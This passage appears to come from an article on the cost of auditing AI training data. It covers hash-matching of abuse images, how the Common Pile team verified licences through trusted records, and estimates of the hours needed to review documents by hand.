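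For child abuse images, computing the hashes is easy, but handling the matches is expensive. Amazon's staff had to review 250 false alarms for every real image.

A developer can't tell who owns a work by reading it, and so has to rely on outside records. For the Common Pile, Biderman and her colleagues accepted licence information only from the original authors, from government datasets whose status the law defines, and from two institutions whose records they trusted, the Library of Congress and the digital library HathiTrust.

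Nobody has published a price per document for such an audit. Building the Common Pile took more than 20 researchers over two years, but that includes collecting the text and training models on it. Part of the work was checking the 1,000 largest web domains by hand, which would have taken 500 hours at half an hour each. Reading a billion documents at two minutes each would take 33 million hours, and whoever read them would still have to look up who published them.
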